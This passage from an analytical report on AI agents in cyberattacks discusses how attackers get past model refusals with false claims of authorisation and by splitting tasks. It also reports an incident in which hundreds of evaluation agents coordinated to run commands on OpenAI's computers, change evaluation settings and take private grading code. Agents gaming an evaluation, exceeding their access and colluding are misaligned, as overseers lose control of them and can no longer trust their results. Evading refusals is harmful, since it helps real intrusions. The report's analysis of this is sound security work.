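False claims of authorisation also appear in the Claude Code campaign and in Dream's account of the attack in Asia. A model often can't tell an authorised penetration test from a crime, because the technical steps are the same and only the permission differs. Cisco Talos adds that some attackers avoid refusals by dividing the work so that no single request reveals the purpose. Refusals also depend on the scaffold, since ARTEMIS ran on models that had refused the same task in Claude Code.

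It is difficult to judge from these cases how well refusals work overall. An attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no attack for a security company to investigate, so the published cases mostly involve people who found a way around refusals. BOSSAI suggests that refusals can at least force a determined attacker to use weaker models. Peter Haigh estimated that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading models. If that gap persists, the protection from any one generation of commercial models is temporary, though an attacker must also pay for the hardware to run a substitute.

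### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack had no criminal operator and no planner-led design. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to an investigation that the independent evaluator METR published in August. In Kim and colleagues' terms, this comes closest to a decentralized team.

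METR could observe the agents' messages and actions but had to infer their motive. It concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), gives the clearest example of what the agents could do as a group. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

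Sharing results can matter far more than the number of agents. As an invented example, suppose an attack needs two discoveries and each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of making either one. If 1,200 agents work separately, one of them must make both discoveries. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005²)^1200 ≈ 0.03.

If the agents share the first discovery, all of them can try for the second. The chance that the group makes both is then

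(1 − 0.995^1200)² ≈ 0.995.

The sharing agents also make about twice as many attempts, but that explains little of the difference. The real agents' chances of success are unknown, and their failures were probably correlated, as in the laboratory tests, which would make the actual benefit smaller. Still, the example shows how a group can reach a result that its members would almost never reach separately.

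OpenAI's account is therefore better evidence of a benefit from communication than anything in the CyberStrikeAI or BOSSAI cases. It shows that the agents operated at great scale and suggests that they were more skilled as a group. But nobody tested whether a single agent could have done the same with the tokens that hundreds of agents used. The account also provides little evidence about planners, since the agents were not meant to have one.

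### Why incidents can't measure multi-agent uplift

Measuring uplift requires knowing how the same attack would have gone with one agent using the same model, tools and budget. None of these cases includes that comparison, and an attacker has no reason to run it. Attackers who build teams may also have more money or experience than those who use a single agent, so their teams could succeed more often even if the extra agents added nothing.

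Failed attacks are also hard to observe, because victims may never notice them and security companies have little reason to write about them. The cases that do include unsuccessful targets have low or uncertain success rates, as with the handful of intrusions among 30 organisations in the Claude Code campaign. Cases also differ in what they count as a successful intrusion, which can be a stolen password, a copied database or full control of a network.

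Many of these cases came to light because the attackers were careless. Acronis found a misconfigured server, Gambit found one that a gang had left exposed, and Malbear found an open directory. Skilled attackers who protect their files are probably underrepresented. Much of what investigators recover may be the agents' own reports, which can be wrong about what the agents achieved.

Companies' choices about what to publish add another bias. TrendAI, Acronis and Dream sell security products or services, and a story about 44 cooperating agents attracts more attention than one about a script and an old password. Suppose there are 1,000 single-agent campaigns and 100 team campaigns, and 5 per cent of each succeed, giving 50 single-agent successes and five team successes. If companies publish one in ten of the single-agent successes and all of the team successes, readers see five of each. A reader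 who knew how many campaigns of each kind there had been would wrongly conclude that teams succeed ten times as often.

Testing the tools that investigators find could help with these problems, which more reports of the same kind would not remove. CyberStrikeAI is open source, so researchers could run it on an emulated network with all its agents and then with only one, using the same model and token limit. They would also need to include defenders, which real attackers have to get past and which the live tests of ARTEMIS largely lacked.
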